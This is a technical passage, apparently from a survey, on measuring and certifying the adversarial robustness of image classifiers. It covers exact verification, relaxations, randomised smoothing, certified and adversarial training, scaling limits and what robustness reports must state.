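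Training also changes the number of unstable ReLUs. A network with the same architecture but trained adversarially with PGD had 546 unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image.

With this method, Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact worst-case accuracy of several MNIST networks on all 10,000 test images and compared it with their accuracy under a PGD attack. The budgets are in the ℓ∞ norm, and the networks labelled "certified" were trained in a way that makes proofs easier.

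| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Exact worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| Fully connected, PGD training | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% |

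PGD overstated accuracy by less than a point at a budget of 0.1 and by 9.76 points at 0.4. At 0.4 it missed adversarial examples for 976 images, or 43% of the images that were correct when clean but had an adversarial example. Each budget has its own trained network, so the growing error may come partly from the training. PGD was most likely to miss an image when the nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the ball. A stronger attack might well have found many of these examples, but the exact answers were needed to know how many existed.

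Whether the method works depends on more than network size. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, the solver reached its 20-minute limit for only 0.31% of images. On an MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, of which about 298 were unstable, it left 16.45% of images undecided.

### Relaxations

An exact solver works with exactly the set of outputs that a network can produce on the allowed images. A relaxation replaces that set with a larger and simpler one. If every output in the larger set gives the correct label, the image is safe. Otherwise, the image may still be safe, because the outputs that give a wrong label may be ones that no allowed image produces.

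The simplest relaxation, interval bound propagation, tracks a lower and an upper bound on the value of each neuron. If the input intervals of a linear layer with weights W and constants k have midpoints c and half-widths ρ, the output intervals have midpoints Wc + k and half-widths |W|ρ, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero.

For an example with two hidden neurons, let u and v be the changes to two pixel values divided by the budget, so that both lie between −1 and 1. Let the margin be

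**2.5 − ReLU(u + v) − ReLU(u − v)**

The lowest margin is 0.5, reached, for example, at u = 1 and v = 0, so the image is safe. Interval propagation bounds both u + v and u − v between −2 and 2. Each ReLU output therefore lies between 0 and 2, and the margin is at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't show whether the label can change. The bound is loose because interval propagation treats the two neurons as independent, while both outputs could be 2 only if u were 2, which is outside the allowed range.

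Linear bounds keep part of that connection. For s between −2 and 2, ReLU(s) never exceeds (s + 2)/2, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. Adding the lines for both neurons gives

**(u + v + 2)/2 + (u − v + 2)/2 = u + 2 ≤ 3**

The effects of v cancel, and the margin is at least −0.5. This bound is 1 higher than the interval bound but still negative. Letting b take any value between 0 and 1 in the integer programme gives the same line.

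### Branch and bound

A verifier can tighten a loose bound by splitting the problem into cases. In the example, it can treat the "on" and "off" states of an unstable ReLU separately.

- If u + v is zero or less, the left ReLU outputs 0. The other outputs at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5.
- If u + v is positive, the left ReLU outputs u + v. The linear bound on the margin is still −0.5, so the verifier splits the other ReLU too. With that ReLU off, the margin is 2.5 − (u + v), which is at least 0.5. With it on, the margin is 2.5 − 2u, again at least 0.5.

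The margin is positive in all three final cases, so the image is safe. This method is called branch and bound. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with each unstable ReLU, but the verifier can drop a case as soon as its bound is positive, and it can stop when it finds a real adversarial example. With unlimited time, the method decides every image, but in practice images that reach the time limit stay undecided.

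Without branching, a relaxation may certify robustness only to perturbations much smaller than those the network withstands. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the largest ℓ∞ distance the best relaxation could certify was less than half the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. The winner in July 2026 was α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds and branch and bound on graphics processors. It adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds by gradient ascent and includes each split in the bound calculation. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

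The problems range from aircraft controllers to image classifiers. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results for some of the image networks.

| Image data | Network | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | residual network | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| CIFAR-10 | small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 123 of 200 |

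The largest network was the easiest to verify, but this doesn't mean that verifiers can certify any network of that size. The VGG-16 problems range from letting the attacker change only one pixel to letting it change all 150,528 pixel values. In the other three sets, the designers had removed the images that simpler linear bounds can prove safe. The transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and verifiers struggled with them at a budget of only 1/255.

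A claimed proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The designers had excluded images for which a long PGD attack found adversarial examples, so false proofs on this set would be hard to detect. Elsewhere in the main track, ACT returned ten incorrect results. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect result, a category that includes invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Rounding can also make proofs wrong near the decision boundary, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with limited precision.

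### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives up on analysing the network's layers and changes how it makes predictions. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the usual guarantee for Gaussian noise. The smoothed model adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies of the image with an ordinary base model, and returns the most common label. If the base model returns that label with probability at least p, and p is above ½, no perturbation with ℓ2 norm below

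**R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)**

can change the smoothed model's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 if p is 0.9 and 0.58 if p is 0.99.

The formula comes from the worst-case base model. Among all base models that return the label with probability p under the noise, shifting the image can lower that probability most for one with a flat boundary between the label and the rest. This boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from the image. A smaller shift leaves more than half of the noisy copies on the label's side, so the majority stays the same.

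The tester has to estimate p from samples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image to pick the likely label and 10,000 new ones to compute a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If this limit is below ½, the model abstains. The expected number of false certificates over 10,000 test images is at most about ten. The number of samples also caps the certified radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit for p is only 0.9993, so with σ = 0.25 the radius cannot exceed 0.80 for any image.

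The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the base model. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes smoothing as an operation that builds a new function from an existing one. The base model may still misclassify x + δ when given that single image without noise. A developer who certifies the vote but deploys the base model alone to save computing time therefore has no guarantee. A tester combining attacks with certificates also has to attack the smoothed model and measure clean accuracy on it.

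Smoothing works on large networks because it uses only their predictions. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that an earlier method combining smoothing with adversarial training has a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 45.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 and 28.0% at a radius of 2.0.

Randomised smoothing is much less useful for the standard ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 1.74 to contain the whole 8/255 cube around a CIFAR-10 image. Certifying that radius with 10,000 samples requires σ of at least 0.55, even when every noisy copy gets the same label, and noise that strong hides most of the content of such a small image.

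### Certified and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10

To reach high certified accuracy under ℓ∞, developers usually train the network so that proofs about it are easy. Instead of the loss at a PGD perturbation, this certified training lowers an upper bound on the loss over the whole of S, often computed with intervals:

**loss at the PGD perturbation ≤ maximum loss over S ≤ loss computed from the bounds**

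Kaulen and colleagues report that the most successful methods use interval bounds, even though these are loose. Some methods, including MTL-IBP, minimise a weighted average of the PGD loss and the interval bound on the loss.

Ladner and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on four CIFAR-10 networks trained with MTL-IBP, using all 10,000 test images and allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. Adding the images on which the verifier ran out of time to the certified ones gives the upper end of the range for worst-case accuracy.

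| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Range for worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Seven-layer, wider | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| Seven-layer | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| Seven-layer, wider | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |

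At 2/255, the narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the ranges overlap, so the wider network may be more robust. Certified accuracy also reflects how easy a network is to check, so it can rank two models in the wrong order.

At 8/255 the ranges are narrow and far below the accuracy of the best-known adversarially trained models. The 2024 model on the RobustBench leaderboard keeps 68.94% accuracy under attack, 33.45 points more than the certified 35.49%. Loose proofs directly explain at most 1.34 points of this difference, because the certified network would have reached only 36.83% even if the verifier had proved every undecided image safe.

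Adversarial examples that the attacks missed on the leaderboard model could explain some of the rest. To explain all of it, the attacks would have had to miss them for almost half of the images counted as robust. That is unlikely for an adversarially trained model, because later attacks on such models have usually lowered AutoAttack's figure by only fractions of a percentage point. No proof rules it out, however, and an attack did miss many adversarial examples on Tjeng and colleagues' network at ε = 0.4.

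Most of the difference therefore seems to be real. The certified network classifies 57.19% of unchanged images correctly, which is less than the leaderboard model achieves under attack. Certified training is a likely cause, because a network with narrow intervals has less freedom to fit the data. Size probably matters too, because leaderboard models are usually much larger than a seven-layer network. We can't separate the two effects from this comparison.

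Loose proofs still contribute indirectly, because developers would have little need for certified training if verifiers gave tight bounds on ordinary adversarially trained networks. How much accuracy is lost to certified training depends on the task. For the MNIST architecture with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found that worst-case accuracy at ε = 0.1 was exactly 95.62% after certified training and between 92.79% and 95.79% after PGD training. Certified training therefore lowered worst-case accuracy by at most 0.17 points and may have raised it.

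Progress with interval-based training at 8/255 has stalled. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned old and new methods equally carefully, the oldest was still among the best for some combinations of clean and certified accuracy. They also found that the common practice of tuning on the test set inflates published results. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) credits the best certified results at this budget to Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes. The 35.49% is therefore a good result for one family of methods, but not the highest certified accuracy achieved.

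## Reading the gap between clean and worst-case accuracy

The difference between clean and worst-case accuracy has an exact meaning. Every input that counts towards worst-case accuracy also counts towards clean accuracy, so subtracting worst-case accuracy from clean accuracy leaves

**accuracy gap = share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly at δ = 0 but misclassifies at some other δ in S**

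This holds only if both measurements use the same model, the same test inputs and the same rule for counting an answer as correct.

The gap measured with an attack is a lower bound on the true gap, and a proof of robustness gives an upper bound. RobustBench lists a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% certified accuracy, so its true gap on the test set is between 12.09 and 12.49 percentage points.

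The gap is small mainly because this network gets so few clean images right. The leading CIFAR-10 model has a gap of 20 points, but it classifies 73.71% of images correctly under attack. A classifier that gives every image the same label has no gap, so the gap is informative only when reported with the two accuracies.

Some papers report an attack success rate instead. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* computes it only over images that the model classifies correctly without an attack. If clean accuracy is 80% and measured robust accuracy is 60%, the gap is 20 percentage points but the success rate is 20/80, or 25%. The paper also does not count abstentions as successes, so a model that may abstain can have a low attack success rate even when attacks cause a large drop in correct answers.

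### The clean accuracy given up for robustness

Training a model to withstand attacks usually lowers its clean accuracy compared with ordinary training. This drop is separate from the gap, which is the difference between a single model's accuracy on clean inputs and on perturbed inputs. *VanillaBench* calls the drop an "accuracy gap", so readers need to check which quantity a paper reports.

Both appear in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, who trained a narrow network and one with layers ten times as wide, and attacked each with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

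| Network | Training | Clean | Under PGD | Gap | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% | 91.9 | 99% |
| Narrow | adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% | 35.7 | 45% |
| Wide | ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% | 91.7 | 96% |
| Wide | adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% | 41.5 | 48% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points for the wide network and 13.3 points for the narrow one. It also reduced the wide network's gap from 91.7 to 41.5 points. After adversarial training, the wide network is more accurate than the narrow one on both clean and attacked images, but its gap is 5.8 points larger because its lead is bigger on clean images.

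Whether adversarial training is worth the 7.9-point loss in clean accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. If a fraction q of inputs arrives with worst-case perturbations and the rest arrives unchanged, the wide network's accuracy is 95.2 − 91.7q after ordinary training and 87.3 − 41.5q after adversarial training. The two are equal at q ≈ 0.16, so adversarial training gives higher accuracy only if attackers alter more than about one input in six. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true when an attacker chooses the error.

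How much clean accuracy adversarial training loses depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, ordinary training gave 99.2% clean accuracy and adversarial training 98.8%. *VanillaBench* estimates the drop for models on the RobustBench leaderboard by comparing each with the published accuracy of an ordinarily trained model of the same architecture. Where it found an exact match, the average drop was 7.9 percentage points for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ (41 models), 14.0 for CIFAR-100 (10 models) and 8.5 for ImageNet (30 models).

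It also compares each robust model with the best ordinary model of any kind, which gives larger drops in accuracy of 12.0, 29.5 and 17.9 points. A user accepts these drops by choosing a robust model over the best available one. They are poor estimates of the accuracy lost to robust training, since they also include differences in architecture and training data. Even the matched figures combine accuracies from separate papers with different training recipes, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained both versions of each network themselves.

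### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training runs PGD on each batch of training images with the weights θ fixed, then moves θ a small step against the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images. The update treats each perturbation δ as a constant, although δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which this is valid. Write the worst-case loss on one input as

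**φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)**

Suppose that S is compact, which for a norm ball means that it is bounded and includes its boundary. Suppose also that L is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that its gradient varies continuously with θ and δ together. The theorem then gives the rate at which φ changes when the weights move in a direction h:

**φ′(θ; h) = max over δ\* of h · ∇θ L(θ, x + δ\*, y)**

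δ\* ranges over all the perturbations that reach the maximum. If there is only one, φ is differentiable and its gradient is the ordinary gradient of the loss at x + δ\*. That perturbation may change with θ, but this does not contribute to the gradient of φ.

The kinks in a neural network's loss violate the theorem's smoothness condition, but Mądry and colleagues reasonably argue that training will almost never land exactly on one. PGD's local maxima are a bigger problem. Mądry and colleagues correctly reply that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set S′ around it, so the theorem applies to an attacker restricted to S′. However, this guarantees progress only against that restricted attacker.

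A step against the gradient can also fail to lower the worst-case loss φ when several perturbations tie for the maximum. Mądry and colleagues derive a corollary that such a step lowers φ for any exact maximiser, provided the gradient is not zero, but a one-weight example contradicts it. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so that φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 2 the only maximiser is δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and lowering θ lowers φ. At θ = 0 every δ gives the same loss. If the search returns δ = 1, the gradient is again 1, but lowering θ now raises φ. The corollary's proof shows that φ rises along the gradient, but with several maximisers φ can rise in the opposite direction too.

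Exact ties are rare, but near-ties may matter, because PGD typically finds many maxima with almost equal loss around an image. A training step that lowers one can leave another as the new worst case. The main support for adversarial training is therefore experimental. The loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training, and the wide network kept 45.8% accuracy under an attack with almost three times as many steps as the one it trained on.

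Network size also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks on PGD examples, the networks predicted one class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

Many later models use a variant called TRADES. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus β times a penalty on the difference between the model's outputs for the clean and perturbed images. A larger β is supposed to increase robustness but reduce clean accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied β for a transformer on CIFAR-10. Lowering it from 6 to 2 raised both clean accuracy, from 93.07% to 95.21%, and accuracy under AutoAttack, from 70.69% to 71.22%.

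### Progress since 2018

The table shows clean and robust accuracy for models that had the highest robust accuracy of their time, all at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The figures up to 2024 come from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards as of April 2026, and use the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has reached. The 2025 figures come from Wu and colleagues, who used AutoAttack.

| Data | Year | Clean | Robust | Gap | Share of correct answers lost |
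|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.10 | 49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 30.16 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | 25.67 | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 22.20 | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% | 20.79 | 22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2019 | 59.23% | 28.42% | 30.81 | 52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2020 | 69.15% | 36.88% | 32.27 | 47% |
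| CIFAR-100 | 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.56 | 43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2025 | 82.45% | 44.07% | 38.38 | 47% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap has more than halved since 2018. About half of the gain in robust accuracy came in the first year, and yearly gains have been much smaller since. For comparison, an ordinary network on the same leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose by more than 15 points, but clean accuracy rose by even more, so the gap grew. Anyone who followed only the gap would wrongly conclude that the models had become worse.

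Much of the improvement came with extra training images. The 2018 model learned from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, while the 2024 leader also used 300 million synthetic ones. Wu and colleagues used 50 million synthetic images and trained their largest model for 10,000 epochs. The leaderboard does not include their result or any model newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same leaders for both datasets.

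For ImageNet at 4/255, *VanillaBench* lists the top entry at 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under AutoAttack, a gap of 16.68 points. In 2019 the robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard had an average clean accuracy of 62.56%. The top entry uses MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a trained network to remove small variations in its internal values. Its robust accuracy may be somewhat too high, because on three CIFAR models with the same operation, attacks that used a stand-in gradient brought accuracy 2.2 to 3.1 points below the AutoAttack figure.

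*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher figure outside the leaderboard, 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its model is larger, with a billion parameters, and was trained on a billion images.

Size generally seems to help on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives paired results for four adversarially trained networks on the same 1,000 images.

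| Network | Parameters | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Gap under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 28.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 25.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 18.7 |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 17.4 |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the architectures differ and the ResNet had a shorter training schedule with weaker data augmentation.

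### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether more computation alone could close the gap on CIFAR-10. They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic datasets of 5 million to 100 million images. The images came from seven generator settings, and their quality was measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images. FID is zero for a perfect generator and ranged from 35.54 to 1.65 across the settings.

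They then fitted formulas that predict the loss from the number of parameters N, the number of training images D and the image quality. For perfect images, two of their three approaches reduce to

**loss = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E**

A, B, α, β and E are constants fitted to the results. The terms with N and D shrink as the model and the dataset grow, but E stays the same. Poorer images raise E, so adding more of them can't make up for their low quality. The formula also predicted the losses on two datasets that were not used in the fit.

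With good images, the model and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. In one fit, the best use of 100 times as much computation is to train a network about 9 times as large on about 11 times as many images. With the poorest images, most of the extra computation should go into the network. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found something similar for certified accuracy, where the benefit of more data eventually faded unless the model grew too.

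Bartoldson and colleagues used these results to choose better settings. Their network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for an earlier leader that had 267 million parameters and used the same amount of training computation. Their largest network, trained with more computation, reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy and still leads the leaderboard.

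The same formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. This is roughly a billion times what the largest network used, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The compute estimate assumes current methods, and better algorithms or architectures could lower it.

The 90% ceiling is a long extrapolation, because the best network is more than 16 points below it. All the networks behind the fits were WideResNets. The formulas predict a TRADES loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images, and a further step converts that loss into accuracy. This is accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% with a different architecture, but that is too far below 90% to test the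 prediction.

### Attacked images that people misread too

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the ceiling reflects a flaw in the test, because some CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 may no longer fit their original label. To check, they asked three people and GPT-4 to classify the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified in the AutoAttack evaluation. Each answer included a confidence rating of high or low. The people later also classified the clean versions.

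An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants chose the same wrong label as the network. The rest showed no clear object. Participants' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so many of their errors came from the perturbations rather than from the poor quality of the photographs.

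The 727 invalid images cannot account for most of the gap. Of the 2,629 test images the network misclassifies under attack, it misclassifies 632 even without an attack, so only the other 1,997 make up its gap of 19.97 points. The invalid images account for 7.3 points of the gap if they include none of the 632, and just under 1 point if they include all of them. Dropping the invalid images from the test set raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

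Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full attacked test set, close to the ceiling from the scaling laws. This figure assumes that people classify all the other 7,371 images correctly. The attack searched for images that fool the network, so the figure isn't a worst-case accuracy for people. A search aimed at human vision might find more images that fool them.

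The agreement between the two estimates is suggestive, but the human study had only three participants, all members of the research team. A classifier could also in principle exceed the ceiling, because the original label still counts as correct on an image that people now read differently.

There seems to be no published repeat of the study with more people. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) offers a little support. Fort attacked his own defence within 8/255, then showed a lecture audience two of the attacked images with a short list of possible labels. The audience mostly read an attacked house as a road and an attacked sea as a mountain, as the model did. This is weak evidence about how often people make the same mistakes as the model, because it comes from the defence's inventor and covers only two images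 with a restricted choice of answers.

Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which a pair of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used in these pairs matched people's choices about half the time, but the average had to be 50%, since exactly one classifier in a pair could agree with any answer. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models, which matched individual people 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. This suggests that robust models make many errors that people do not share, but it does not test the 90% ceiling, because the pictures were not bounded perturbations of photographs.

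### Large pretrained encoders and vision-language models

Large pretrained models do not become robust without robust training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers with many architectures and training methods, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. The gap for these models is almost as large as their clean accuracy, so a more accurate model tends to have a larger gap.

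The same paper used a milder attack for its main results because AutoAttack left too little difference between models. A strong attack with a smaller budget would be better, since the result would still estimate a worst-case accuracy. Huang and colleagues did this with their 42 pretrained encoders, using an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, a twelfth of the usual ImageNet value.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models trained on datasets of about a million to 22 billion images. Its attacks are black-box and do not stay within a norm ball, so its success rates are weak evidence of the size of the gap at a given ε.

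A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes an answer. A white-box attack can keep the prompt fixed and change the pixels to raise the cross-entropy of the correct answer's words, using gradients backpropagated through the language model and the image encoder. The tester then needs a rule for deciding whether the written answer is correct. This is easy for classification with a fixed list of labels but not for free descriptions of an image.

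*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) prepares a 20-billion-parameter version of the vision-language model InternVL 3.5 for such a test by retraining its image encoder with a method called FARE. FARE keeps the encoder's output for a perturbed image close to the original encoder's output for the clean one, so the language model can stay unchanged. The inner maximisation takes only two PGD steps of 2/255 per update. In the run with a budget of 12/255, those steps move a pixel value by at most 4/255, so they search only a small part of the ball.

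In the paper's evaluation, the model classifies images from Attack-Bard, which earlier researchers had perturbed using other models. Because these are transferred attacks, accuracy on them can be much higher than worst-case accuracy. The program also fixes how many tokens the model may use for reasoning before it answers. The result depends on this limit, which ordinary classifiers do not have.

So far, few evaluations of large vision-language models report both clean and white-box accuracy at a stated budget, using an attack as thorough as AutoAttack. We therefore can't assume that the gaps measured on CIFAR and ImageNet apply to these models.

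### What a report must state

Two gaps are comparable only if the reports behind them give the following.

1. The complete system under test, including any step that processes the image first. For a vision-language model, this includes the prompt, the reasoning allowance and the rule for marking answers.

2. The test images and their number, with clean accuracy measured on the same ones. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tests robustness on a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images to save computation. With 2,500 images and a robust accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 0.8 points relative to the full test set, more than the difference between many neighbouring leaderboard entries.

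3. The norm, the budget and the pixel scale, with a check that every final image lies within S around the original. Fort found that an attack on his defence had started each new round from the previous round's output and measured the 8/255 limit from there. The perturbations could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds, and the attack's inventors acknowledged the mistake. Within the correct limit, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 instead of nearly zero, though for a stronger version of the defence.

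4. The attack, with its loss, steps, restarts and any part written for the model. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% for one training method under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. With a clean accuracy of 79.81%, the gap is 28.5 points by one attack and 37.4 by the other. AutoAttack can fall short too. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy dropped from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples computed on a related network.

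5. The treatment of abstentions and random predictions, which has to be the same for clean and attacked images.

6. The training data, including synthetic images and any pretraining. A report that also makes a claim about the cost of robustness needs the clean accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training on the same data.

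## Explaining why the gap exists

Networks trained in the ordinary way lose nearly all their accuracy under attack. Adversarial training recovers part of it but usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Researchers have attributed the gap to the data, the number of training examples, the size of the network and the training objective.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can have both very high clean accuracy and high worst-case accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

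With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 52% of the time. The average of all the weak features has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99.99% of the time. An ordinary classifier is therefore more accurate if it relies on the average instead of the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time. But an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η = 0.08 can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, and the average then almost always has the wrong sign. It cannot flip the strong feature, which has size 1.

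If a classifier's clean error rate is at most e (the paper writes δ), Tsipras and colleagues prove that

**worst-case accuracy ≤ e × p / (1 − p)**

The proof requires p to be at least 0.5 and below 1, and ε to be at least 2η. For p = 0.95 and a clean accuracy of 99%, the limit on robust accuracy is 0.01 × 19 = 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, it is 76%.

The limit follows from counting the inputs on which the strong and weak features disagree. Without an attack, they disagree on 5% of inputs, where the weak features are right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of these inputs, so it must follow the weak features on at least four-fifths of them. The attack makes the features disagree on the other 95% of inputs, where the strong feature is right. The classifier follows the strong feature on at most a fifth of those, so its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95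 × 0.2 = 19%.

More data cannot help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. For linear classifiers in this model, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% worst-case accuracy, while adversarial training gives p (here 95%) for both. The model can therefore explain why ordinary networks fail under attack and why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. It does not explain why real networks still have a large gap after adversarial training, because adversarial training reduces the gap to zero in the model.

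They also looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that separate handwritten 5s from 7s. They ranked the pixels by correlation with the label and gave an ordinary classifier more and more of them. Beyond a certain number, adding weakly correlated pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. An adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold set by ε.

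### Fragile features in real images

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that deep networks rely on similar weak signals in photographs. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst δ in S for each input. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called "non-robust", or fragile.

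In their main experiment, they trained a new network on images whose labels looked wrong. They took a training image, chose another class as the target, and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict the target. They then gave the perturbed image the target's label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained the new network only on such images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

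| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird". If perturbations only exploited quirks of one network, a new network could not learn anything from them about real images. With random targets, a little information about the visible object might leak into the new labels. Leakage is unlikely to explain the 43.7%, because in that case the visible object is consistently paired with a wrong class, and accuracy is still far above the 10% expected from guessing.

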